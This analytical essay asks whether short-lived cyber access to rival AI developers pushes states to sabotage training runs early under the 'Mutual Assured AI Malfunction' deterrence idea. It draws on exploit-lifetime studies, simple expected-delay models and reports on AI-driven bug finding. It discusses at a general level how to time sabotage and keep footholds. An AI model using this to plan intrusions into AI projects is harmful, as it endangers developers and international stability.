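# Perishable cyber access and the pressure to sabotage rival AI projects early

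## The argument that short-lived access pushes states to sabotage early

A state can try to disrupt another state's artificial intelligence (AI) project by breaking into the project's computers, but this access is rarely permanent. It depends on software flaws that the other side may repair and on hidden footholds in its networks that the other side may discover, or may erase by accident during routine maintenance. A state that expects to lose its access therefore has a reason to sabotage the project while it still can. If its rivals reason the same way, a peace that rests on the threat of sabotage may not hold.

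Suppose an intelligence service has had hidden access to a foreign AI developer's network for a year. It reads the engineers' messages, follows the company's largest training run (the months-long computation that produces a new model), and has worked out how to spoil that run. Then it learns that the company will rebuild the network next month, with new servers and new credentials for all staff. The service can sabotage the run now, wait and hope that its access survives the rebuild, or give up that access and try to break in again later. The rival's AI is no more dangerous than it was last week, but the service may soon lose its ability to interfere with it. If the service does sabotage the run, the investigation afterwards would probably uncover its access and end the spying.

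### From software flaw to sabotage

By this point the service has done most of the work of a cyber operation. The work begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. If the product's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, and no patch exists. The attackers then need an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of the flaw. They use it to enter part of the network and establish a foothold, a hidden presence that lets them return. They then usually spend a long time learning which machines matter, who has authority over them and what the staff would notice. The last step is the effect itself, which may be a slower training run, a worse model or failed equipment.

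Access to a target consists of an exploit, a foothold, credentials and knowledge of the system. Each part can fail separately. A patch closes the flaw, a password change voids the stolen credentials, and a new computing cluster can make months of study useless. Some exploits last for years and others for days, but all such access is perishable, meaning that the defender's actions or ordinary changes to the system may end it even if nobody uses it.

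Formal models of cyber conflict describe this with two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the probability that access left unused still works in the next period. Stealth (S) is the probability that it still works in the next period after the attacker has used it. (Security engineers use "persistence" differently, for an intruder's ability to stay on a machine through restarts.) The planned rebuild lowers both. Because the foothold will probably disappear anyway, the service loses very little by exposing it, much less than in a normal month, when the foothold would otherwise survive. Faster replenishment, the rate at which a state can replace lost access, reduces the pressure to act early, because a service that can break in again within a week has little reason to hurry.

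Unlike cyber access, missiles in silos cannot be disabled by a software update that a rival installs on its own computers. The state that would fire them owns, guards, tests and repairs them. Nuclear planners worried long before cyber operations existed that a state might launch its missiles early for fear of losing them on the ground. But an enemy could destroy them only by attacking, which would have started a war. A foothold in a rival's network can vanish during routine maintenance, without the system administrator or the government ever knowing it was there.

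### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The durability of access became a question for AI policy in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state, and that rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close. States would then deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a regime the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

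The threatened actions form an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage to learn what its rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage, which it intends to keep undetected or at least untraceable. The next steps are overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, interprets the lower rungs as giving the rival a chance to back down and letting an attacker try mild measures first when it is unsure whether they will work.

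Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage relatively easy, and they advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks so that they do not need to use kinetic attacks. They list preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers among the "tame" technical tasks, as opposed to "wicked" problems that have no settled solution. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as the only item on their list whose benefit is not obvious.

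A deterrent threat is supposed to stay unused as long as the rival behaves. One trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks has named is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. A state following this plan would hold its cyber access in reserve until the rival reached that point, which might take years, and perishable access may not last that long. The access is also hard to use as a visible threat, since proving that it exists gives the network's owner reason to search for it. A larger arsenal would help, because losing any one route would matter less, but most of it would still depend on flaws in computers the state doesn't control.

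### The argument in five premises

No single text contains the whole argument that perishable access makes peace unstable. The version below is reconstructed from writings on cyber conflict and on MAIM.

1. Cyber access to a rival's AI project is perishable.
2. The expected loss of access is a reason to use it sooner.
3. This pressure is mutual, and it grows in a crisis.
4. Sabotaging an AI project is easier than defending it.
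5. Mutual kinetic vulnerability, in which each side can physically destroy the other's AI facilities and neither can prevent it, does not restrain covert sabotage.

If all five hold, a peace that rests on covert sabotage is unstable. States will act before the danger they fear arrives, and each will expect the others to do the same.

The argument assumes that states want to stop each other's AI projects. Oscar Delaney examines this assumption for China and the United States in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He restates MAIM as three claims: China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the ones before, which makes the probability of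 all three about 25 percent. None of his claims concerns how long access lasts. The political scientist Karl Mueller raises a similar doubt about motive in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He suggests that China's leaders might be content to follow closely behind American developers, in which case they would want to spy on the projects and leave them running.

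Premise 1, that access perishes, is an open question in the literature on AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage is possible. They suggest that the number of usable methods might fall to zero as each side strengthens its defenses and uses up its methods, which would make the regime unstable in the long run. In the argument from haste, states would also foresee this loss and act before it happened.

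The pressure in premise 2 arises because a state that expects to lose its access has a reason to use it early. Suppose sabotage today would set the rival back four months, while sabotage next month, with the training run nearer completion, would set it back six. If P, the probability that the access still works next month, is 0.9, waiting gives an expected delay of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 months, and the state does better to wait. If the rebuild cuts P to 0.5, waiting gives an expected delay of only 3 months, and the state does better to act now. The two options are equal when P is two thirds. This is a pure case of use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because the state's only reason to act now is that it may lose its access later.

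The calculation leaves out the possibility that the state will find next month that it doesn't need sabotage. Losing access would not harm a state that never needs to use it. A government that sincerely wanted MAIM to work, and hoped the threat alone would be enough, should put some weight on that possibility. In recent work on AI, the nearest statement of premise 2 is in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which lists among the features of cyber conflict that its weapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. But the same list includes the importance of surprise, which would favor an early strike even if access lasted forever.

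**Premise 3 makes the pressure mutual.** Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that the other may strike. Perishable access could weaken it because defenders who expect an attack search their networks, replace credentials and disconnect machines, so P falls for both sides just when both most want to keep their options. Sabotage under MAIM is preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a crisis, a state might also attack preemptively because it expects the rival to strike soon.

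Several authors predict this kind of instability but attribute it to other causes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" caused by uncertainty about how far the rival's AI has come. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later added that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, since nuclear peace rested on each side's assurance that it could still retaliate after a first strike, not on constant threats of preemption. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility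 of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. This result follows from the payoffs, without any assumption that access expires.

**Sabotage is easier than defense.** The MAIM paper asserts premise 4 outright, referring to "the relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that security at most AI labs is lax and that better defenses would slow developers in the race. Delaney points to the concentration of computing power in a few places. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, data centers now being built are not on track to withstand the most capable states. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that reached a similar conclusion about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft is easier than sabotage,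 though, because a thief has to copy the files only once, while a saboteur has to change something and cause lasting harm.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, observes that even states with strong cyber forces have seldom managed to cause severe, targeted damage, including in open war. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. Both objections concern offense dominance, the condition in which a successful attack takes fewer resources, relative to what is at stake, than a successful defense.

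Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Developers who often hunt for intruders and rebuild their networks make access short-lived, but they also make sabotage hard. If developers are careless, sabotage is easy, but a foothold may last for years, so the saboteur can wait. The premises are most compatible when defenses are weak and about to improve. Mowshowitz expects something close to this, with cyberattacks becoming harder once developers defend themselves seriously and accept the tradeoffs.

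**Physical vulnerability does not restrain covert sabotage.** Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Two great powers that can strike each other's data centers with missiles and drones might be expected to hold back for fear of losing their own. Kreps and colleagues, drawing on Mueller's chapter, give a reason why that fear may not extend to covert attacks. Everyone would know about a large missile strike, but a cyberattack or an act of sabotage might stay hidden, and a state cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, unlike missile strikes.

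Secrecy protects a saboteur only while it holds. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A saboteur who does more harm than intended and is then identified could face much more severe retaliation.

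## What can be lost, and how long it lasts

Premise 1, that access perishes, is a common view in writing on cyber conflict. Perkovich and Levite (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, write that cyber weapons may be viable "only for short or at least uncertain amounts of time". A state whose access will last exactly six months has a deadline, but one whose access may last a week or ten years has no date to plan around, and on most days it can wait until tomorrow at little risk. The risk of waiting depends on which part of its access is likely to fail, because the flaw, the exploit, the foothold and the knowledge of the target fail for different reasons and at different speeds.

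### How each part of access fails

A zero-day is valuable because few people know about it. That secrecy ends when the vendor, an independent researcher, a criminal or a rival intelligence service also finds the flaw. It can also end through theft. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible. The attacker learns of the loss if the finder publishes the flaw or the vendor issues a patch. But if a rival service finds the flaw and quietly protects its own machines, the attacker doesn't find out and keeps relying on a tool that no longer works against that rival.

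An exploit can stop working while the flaw behind it is still secret, because programmers constantly rewrite software for reasons unrelated to security and sometimes remove a flaw without knowing about it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, report that the vulnerability researchers they interviewed lost most of their exploits this way and fewer to rediscovery. An attacker that knows which version the target runs can detect such a loss by testing the exploit on its own copy of that version. A patch does not disable an exploit until the target installs it, and nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm six years after the patch against it came out.

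An attack does not immediately use up an exploit. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* argues that the attacker can reuse the weapon, sometimes against the same target, until the target has detected the attack, found the flaw, analyzed the weapon, and written and installed a patch. A weapon that is hard to detect or analyze therefore has higher stealth (S).

The foothold can outlast both the flaw and the exploit, because an intruder who is inside no longer needs the original way in. It ends when defenders find and remove it, or when someone replaces the machine, reinstalls its software or changes the credentials. The intruder sees that contact has stopped but often cannot tell whether a security team or a technician doing routine work cut it off. Defenders who find a foothold may also leave it in place to watch the intruder, who then sees no change.

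Security firms publish "dwell times", the number of days intruders spent in a network before discovery. These figures cover only intruders who were caught. They also mix spies with criminals, including extortionists, who reveal themselves when they demand a ransom. A short median dwell time is therefore weak evidence of how long states' best-hidden footholds last. American agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

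Knowledge of the target tends to fade gradually. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the political scientist Max Smeets describes the preparations for Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The United States and Israel, which allegedly made Stuxnet, mapped the plant and built a replica to test their code, using centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days in Microsoft products. If one of them had been patched early, its makers would have lost that exploit but kept the replica and everything they had learned from it. New equipment at Natanz would have made more of their knowledge out of date, and without access to the plant they might not have learned of the change.

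A saboteur benefits when the victim doesn't suspect an attack, and this advantage disappears only through use. According to Smeets, many Iranian scientists at first blamed the broken centrifuges on mistakes, and some lost their jobs over it. After Stuxnet, engineers in the same position would suspect a cyberattack immediately.

### Why some cyberweapons last longer than others

A cyberweapon's life cycle begins when someone discovers a flaw. An exploit is then built, deployed and detected, and the cycle ends once a patch has been released and installed on most machines. Smeets's *A Matter of Time* uses this life cycle to argue that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in how temporary their power to do harm is, both in kind and in degree. It also develops six propositions about why some cyberweapons lose this power sooner than others, based on the type of vulnerability, the means of access,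 the payload (the part that does the damage), the attacker and the defender.

Each factor could affect how long access lasts. Owners can patch software in an afternoon, but a flaw in a chip may stay until they buy new chips. Disconnecting a machine from the internet ends access through that connection, but may not end access through a supplier. Owners will probably investigate if a payload wrecks their equipment, but they may mistake a slight slowdown for wear. Detection also depends on how well the attacker hides and how hard the defender looks.

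Ablon and Bogart's data allow a partial test of the technical factors. They compared exploits by type of flaw, platform, open or closed source code, and class of exploit, and found no statistically significant difference in lifetime. Their sample had only 127 exploits, with few losses in some categories, so the comparison could have missed real differences. The data also didn't cover payloads, how well the attackers hid, or how well the defenders searched.

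Smeets concludes that transience benefits great powers. The likely reason is that a large service has the resources to keep replacing what it loses. Once Ablon and Bogart's suppliers had found an exploitable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, and only 10 percent of exploits took more than 90 days. Finding the flaw generally took longer. The argument about AI sabotage mostly concerns the United States and China. Both are well placed to do this work continuously, so neither has much to fear from losing a single exploit. The pressure to sabotage early would be greater for a smaller state with only one way in.

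Smeets also suggests that transience may explain why states deploy cyberweapons less than espionage tools. A government that expects a weapon to expire can hurry to use it, but it can also decide the weapon isn't worth building.

### How long exploits last

Ablon and Bogart studied exploits from a private research group that they call BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection probably resembles a state's arsenal more closely than public lists of flaws do. It held 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, excluding another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. By March 2016, the flaws behind 66 of the exploits were still unknown to the public and present in current software. Security patches had closed the flaws behind 69, and code rewrites had removed those behind 21. Another 13 relied on flaws that Ablon and Bogart call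 immortal, because the makers of the affected products no longer issued updates.

Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long the underlying flaw stayed secret for 127 exploits, using a method that accounts for flaws still secret when the study ended. A quarter had become public after 1.51 years, half after 5.07 years and three quarters after 9.53 years. The average is harder to calculate because so many flaws were still secret. Assuming that the risk of discovery stays constant over time, they estimated it at 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval: 5.39 to 8.84 years).

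If exploits face a constant risk of loss and last 6.9 years on average, their persistence (P) is about 0.87 per year, or 0.99 per month. Early losses were somewhat faster. Losing a quarter of the exploits within 18 months corresponds to a P closer to 0.83 per year over that period.

These numbers probably overstate how long an exploit works against a target that keeps its software up to date. Ablon and Bogart left out exploits lost to code rewrites, although their interviewees named code changes as the main cause of loss, so the 6.9-year figure measures how long a flaw stays out of public view. That figure also excludes most of the flaws BUSBY bought from outsiders. The purchased flaws that became public did so after an average of only 1.4 years.

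Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a stockpile other people find each year, assuming that its owner regularly discards whatever has become public. The median was 5.76 percent for a one-year interval and 0.87 percent for 90 days. Without discarding, the share was about 40 percent over the full 14 years. The one-year figure is well below the 13 percent a year implied by an average life of 6.9 years, though both come from the same collection. The lower figure covers a larger group, including exploits lost to rewrites and exploits of uncertain status, and a median gives little weight to the occasional year with many discoveries. Six percent is therefore probably too low to use in a model as the yearly risk of losing an exploit.

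Herr and colleagues found higher rates of rediscovery with a different method. They collected reports of serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and counted the flaws that a second, independent party had also reported.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
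| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Older accounts of this work give higher rates. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the first version's rates of 15 to 20 percent. Herr and colleagues later removed duplicates that came from automated testing or from one person reporting twice, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

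The gap between the two studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, someone else had found 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, compared with 0.87 percent of RAND's. Much of this gap probably comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to the vendor, and states don't report flaws they want to keep. Publicly reported flaws may also be easier to find than those a professional team selects for use in operations. The RAND sample is the better guide to a state's arsenal, but it is small, and outsiders can't check it because it is secret. Herr and colleagues published their data but decline to draw firm conclusions from them about the flaws that intelligence agencies hold.

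The count of rediscovered flaws has errors in both directions. It misses rediscoveries made after a patch becomes public, when people have little reason to report a flaw, and those made by criminals and spies, who do not report them. But it may also include some that were not independent, because researchers followed each other's work.

Neither study measures how often a saboteur's target secretly finds the same flaw, which is what the saboteur most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap between two rival services could be higher than their figure, because the services search in similar ways, or lower, because neither needs many exploits for any one target. Both studies also predate AI systems that search for flaws on a large scale, and those systems may have shortened these lifetimes considerably.

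### When an operation needs several parts at once

Suppose that sabotaging a training run requires an exploit, a foothold, a set of credentials and an accurate picture of the computing cluster, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving the year. The chance that all four survive is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the operation has about a one in three chance of breaking within a year even though each part is fairly durable. Over two years, the chance of survival falls to 0.43.

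In practice, a single event often breaks several links. A network rebuild can remove the foothold, void the credentials and make the picture of the cluster obsolete on the same day. If each link still has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, shared causes make the operation more likely to survive, because failures are concentrated in fewer years. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an event that breaks all four links, and separate risks account for the rest of each link's 10 percent chance of failure. The operation then has a 77 percent chance of surviving the year. If all four links always failed together, it would have a 90 percent chance.

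Shared causes have the opposite effect on backups, making them less useful. A state with two complete and independent routes into the target, each with a 0.66 chance of lasting the year, has a 0.88 chance of keeping at least one. If part of each route's risk instead comes from a rebuild that would end both, and that rebuild has a one in four chance of happening, the chance of keeping at least one drops to 0.74. If the two routes always fail together, it is 0.66, the same as with one route.

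Exploits for the same software tend to fail together. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees said that when one flaw is published, other researchers search the same part of the code. Herr and colleagues note that the Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for years before two teams found it within days of each other. A state that holds ten exploits for one program could therefore lose several of them at about the same time.

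The 0.66 is the chance of getting through the year without an interruption, and an interruption may not be permanent. *Cyber Warfare* argues that a weapon is less fragile than any one of its parts because the infrastructure behind it lets the attacker update those parts, even after deploying the weapon on the target's systems. This works as long as the attacker can still reach those systems. An intruder who loses one exploit can use a surviving foothold to install another, but has to break in again from outside if a rebuild removes everything. Shared causes of failure can make interruptions rarer, but they also make recovery much harder.

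### Access to an AI developer

An AI developer changes its systems faster than most targets do. It revises its training software constantly and moves to new clusters as new chips arrive. If code changes are the main cause of lost exploits, an exploit for the developer's own software will probably last much less than 6.9 years. Detailed knowledge of the cluster that trained one model may also help little with the next.

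The same pace of change also creates new openings. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw that nobody could exploit in the 32-bit version of a system but that became exploitable in the 64-bit version, where it lasted more than five years. Rapid change makes access expire sooner, but it may also make lost access quicker to replace, which would ease the pressure to act early.

Other things the developer relies on change slowly, including operating systems and network equipment that thousands of other organizations use, and industrial equipment for power and cooling. Ablon and Bogart note that industrial control systems often keep old software for a long time because updates would interrupt the work. Access to those systems may last for years, and so may knowledge of the company's staff and routines. How long a sabotage plan stays usable depends on which parts of the developer's business it needs.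 A plan to subtly spoil one model needs current knowledge of the training software, which changes fastest, whereas a plan simply to cause delay may need only parts that seldom change.

Long-lived access of this kind weakens premise 1. In the earlier example, waiting was better as long as the monthly P was above two thirds. The operation with four independent links, which survives a year with probability 0.66, has a monthly P of about 0.965, so the state would do much better to wait. Even an operation with only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year would have a monthly P of about 0.83, still above the threshold.

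The routine risk of losing access is thus a weak reason to act this month, even when access will almost certainly be lost eventually. A known date, such as that of the planned rebuild, is a stronger reason because it can push P below the threshold at once.

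## How AI bug-finding changes the lifetime of access

AI systems do a growing share of the search for flaws. Defenders use them to find and repair old flaws, so exploits stop working sooner. This lowers persistence (P) and adds to the pressure to sabotage early. Attackers use them to find new flaws and write new exploits, which raises replenishment and relieves that pressure.

### Persistence and replenishment together

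Let R be the probability that a state that loses its access has another working route by the next month. Its chance of having some access next month is then P + (1 − P)R. In the earlier example, sabotage set the rival back four months if the state acted at once and six if it waited a month and still had access, so waiting was better whenever the chance of still having access was above two thirds. The table applies that rule to four invented cases.

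| Who uses AI to find flaws | P | R | Chance of access next month | Expected delay from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.7 months | Wait |
| Defenders only | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.7 months | Act now |
| Attackers only | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 5.8 months | Wait |
| Both sides | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 4.3 months | Wait |

P is 0.6 both when only defenders adopt the tools and when both sides do, but the better choice differs between the two cases. So a large number of patches doesn't by itself show that the pressure to sabotage early has grown. If defenders get the new tools first, the pressure may rise for a while, then ease once attackers have them too.

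A state that can quickly replace lost access also loses less if using a foothold exposes it. Such a state might sabotage more often, but not out of fear of losing access.

P and R are not independent when both sides search the same software with similar models. An attacker's new exploit may rest on a flaw that the defender's model is about to find, so the replacement could also expire quickly. There are early signs of such collisions. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined the flaws that the AI developer Anthropic had found with its own models, and counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). VulnCheck also describes a flaw in OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

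### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company expected others to build similar models soon. Anthropic gave access to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their products first.

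Some of the flaws it found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A state with an exploit for either flaw would have had good reason to expect the exploit to keep working.

According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

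These counts do not establish that the model itself was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). No comparable test existed for finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But the organizations had also started spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

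It makes little difference to a state with a stock of exploits whether a better model or a bigger budget uncovered the flaws those exploits rely on. The cause matters more for forecasting, because a surge in spending can end.

Epoch AI also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. This suggests that attackers lose exploits in waves. The first thorough scan of a code base removes many old flaws. The remaining flaws are harder to find, so exploits that use them may last longer than the average exploit did before.

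Several Glasswing partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. If the flaws behind a state's exploits also became public ten times as fast, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, and monthly P would fall from 0.99 to about 0.89. That would be a severe loss for whoever maintains the stockpile, but P would still be well above the two-thirds threshold. Discovery would have to be about 34 times as fast for P to fall that far. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because a state keeps the flaws that are hard to find. But it also assumes that losses are spread evenly over time, when a scan would cause many at once.

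### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic has also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By November 2, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The share patched had doubled to about 12 percent, but reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

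Those reports came from a much longer list of 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent to be real. Checking and repairing flaws both take skilled people, and in May Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many of the flaws would be of little use to a saboteur. Among those for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that way. Even so, a list of thousands of real, unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing, because a state could use it to replenish its stock at once.

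Commercial vendors have moved faster. Palo Alto Networks' spring release contained over five times the usual number of patches, and companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An AI developer that scans its own training software can work at this speed because it can change that software without anyone's permission. But it has to wait for outsiders to repair the slower-changing systems it relies on. AI scanning is therefore likely to shorten an attacker's access most in the developer's own software, where access was already short.

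Ordinary organizations are still slow to install patches. Their median time to patch was 43 days in the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. The median a year earlier was 32 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 percent. Much of this deterioration probably predates Mythos Preview. A developer worried about sabotage by a foreign state should patch faster than the median, but if it doesn't, old exploits will keep working against it for weeks after the patch comes out.

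Attackers have become quicker to exploit published flaws. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of published flaws rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, but the number known to be under attack rose by only 10 percent.

Garrity's data also allow a rough test of whether attackers hurried to use their zero-days before they expired. If they had, a larger share of the exploited flaws should have been in use by the day they became public. That share instead fell from 28.93 percent in 2025 to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence about states, because the period includes less than three months after the launch of Glasswing, a third of the flaws were in software for managing websites, and a covert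 operation against one AI developer could easily have escaped notice.

Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. Anthropic expects the models that find bugs to make software much safer eventually, but calls the interim, when discovery is rapid and patching is slow, a new source of risk. During that period, slow patching preserves some existing access and rapid discovery provides more, so the pressure to act early may be lower than headlines about thousands of flaws suggest, though it would rise if patching suddenly caught up.

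### What a proof closes

A scan can find flaws, but it can't show that none are left. Formal verification can show this, within limits, because it is a mathematical proof about a program's behavior that a computer checks step by step. These proofs used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

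The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about every possible input and then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to OpenNET (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process that fuzzing had missed.

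An exploit that needs a memory error on one of those paths cannot work, and a better model won't find a new error there. P and R both go to zero for that kind of access. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* presents this as a way out of the race to patch, since security could rest on showing that flaws are absent if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce.

However, the proofs cover only a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the whole run of an x86 program under Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out a more basic limit. A proof covers only its own model and specification (the statement that someone chooses to prove), and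 they say that writing these well has become the hard part. For example, a library that never crashes may still give a stranger permissions that its owner meant to withhold.

Much software also has no proof of correctness yet. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to translate CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into a language for proofs. By November, the agents had covered 16 percent of it and the work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the program or corrupt its memory. AI developers write much of their training software in Python, so repairing these bugs could remove a saboteur's access, while the remaining 84 percent may still contain bugs a saboteur could use.

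Even complete proofs for all of a developer's software would leave other ways in:

- An insider already has permission to be there, and so does an intruder with stolen credentials. The software works exactly as proved when either of them logs in.
- An administrator can configure sound software badly, for instance by leaving a storage system open to the internet.
- The proof assumes that the processor behaves as the model describes, which a hardware flaw would violate.
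- Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries, remove the need to trust the compiler that produced it. They don't help if a supplier delivers an altered version and nobody checks that it is the one with the proof.

These routes are already common. In Verizon's data, 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, so about 69 percent began in some other way. Most of those attackers were probably criminals looking for easy targets, but states can use the same routes.

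### A stockpile facing a scan

Suppose a state holds ten exploits for software that a rival's AI developer uses, and learns that the developer will scan its whole code base with a new model next quarter. Suppose also that each exploit has a 50 percent chance of surviving the scan. If those chances were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. But the same model will scan all the code, and if it finds one flaw, it will probably find others of the same kind. If the ten exploits survive or fail together, the chance of losing them all is 50 percent.

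With the same payoffs as before, but a quarter instead of a month, the expected delay is now 3 months from waiting and 4 from acting at once. The state should hurry if it can carry out the sabotage before the scan. If it still lacks a foothold and a working knowledge of the training cluster, a quarter may be too short to acquire both.

The attacker can, however, use the exploits to get in. It may then keep its access after the exploits stop working, and it can look for credentials, which scanning the code for bugs won't invalidate. If attackers rush, they will therefore most likely rush to break in and leave sabotage for later. This is less drastic than early sabotage, but the developer may not see the difference, since a sudden wave of intrusions looks much like preparation for an attack.

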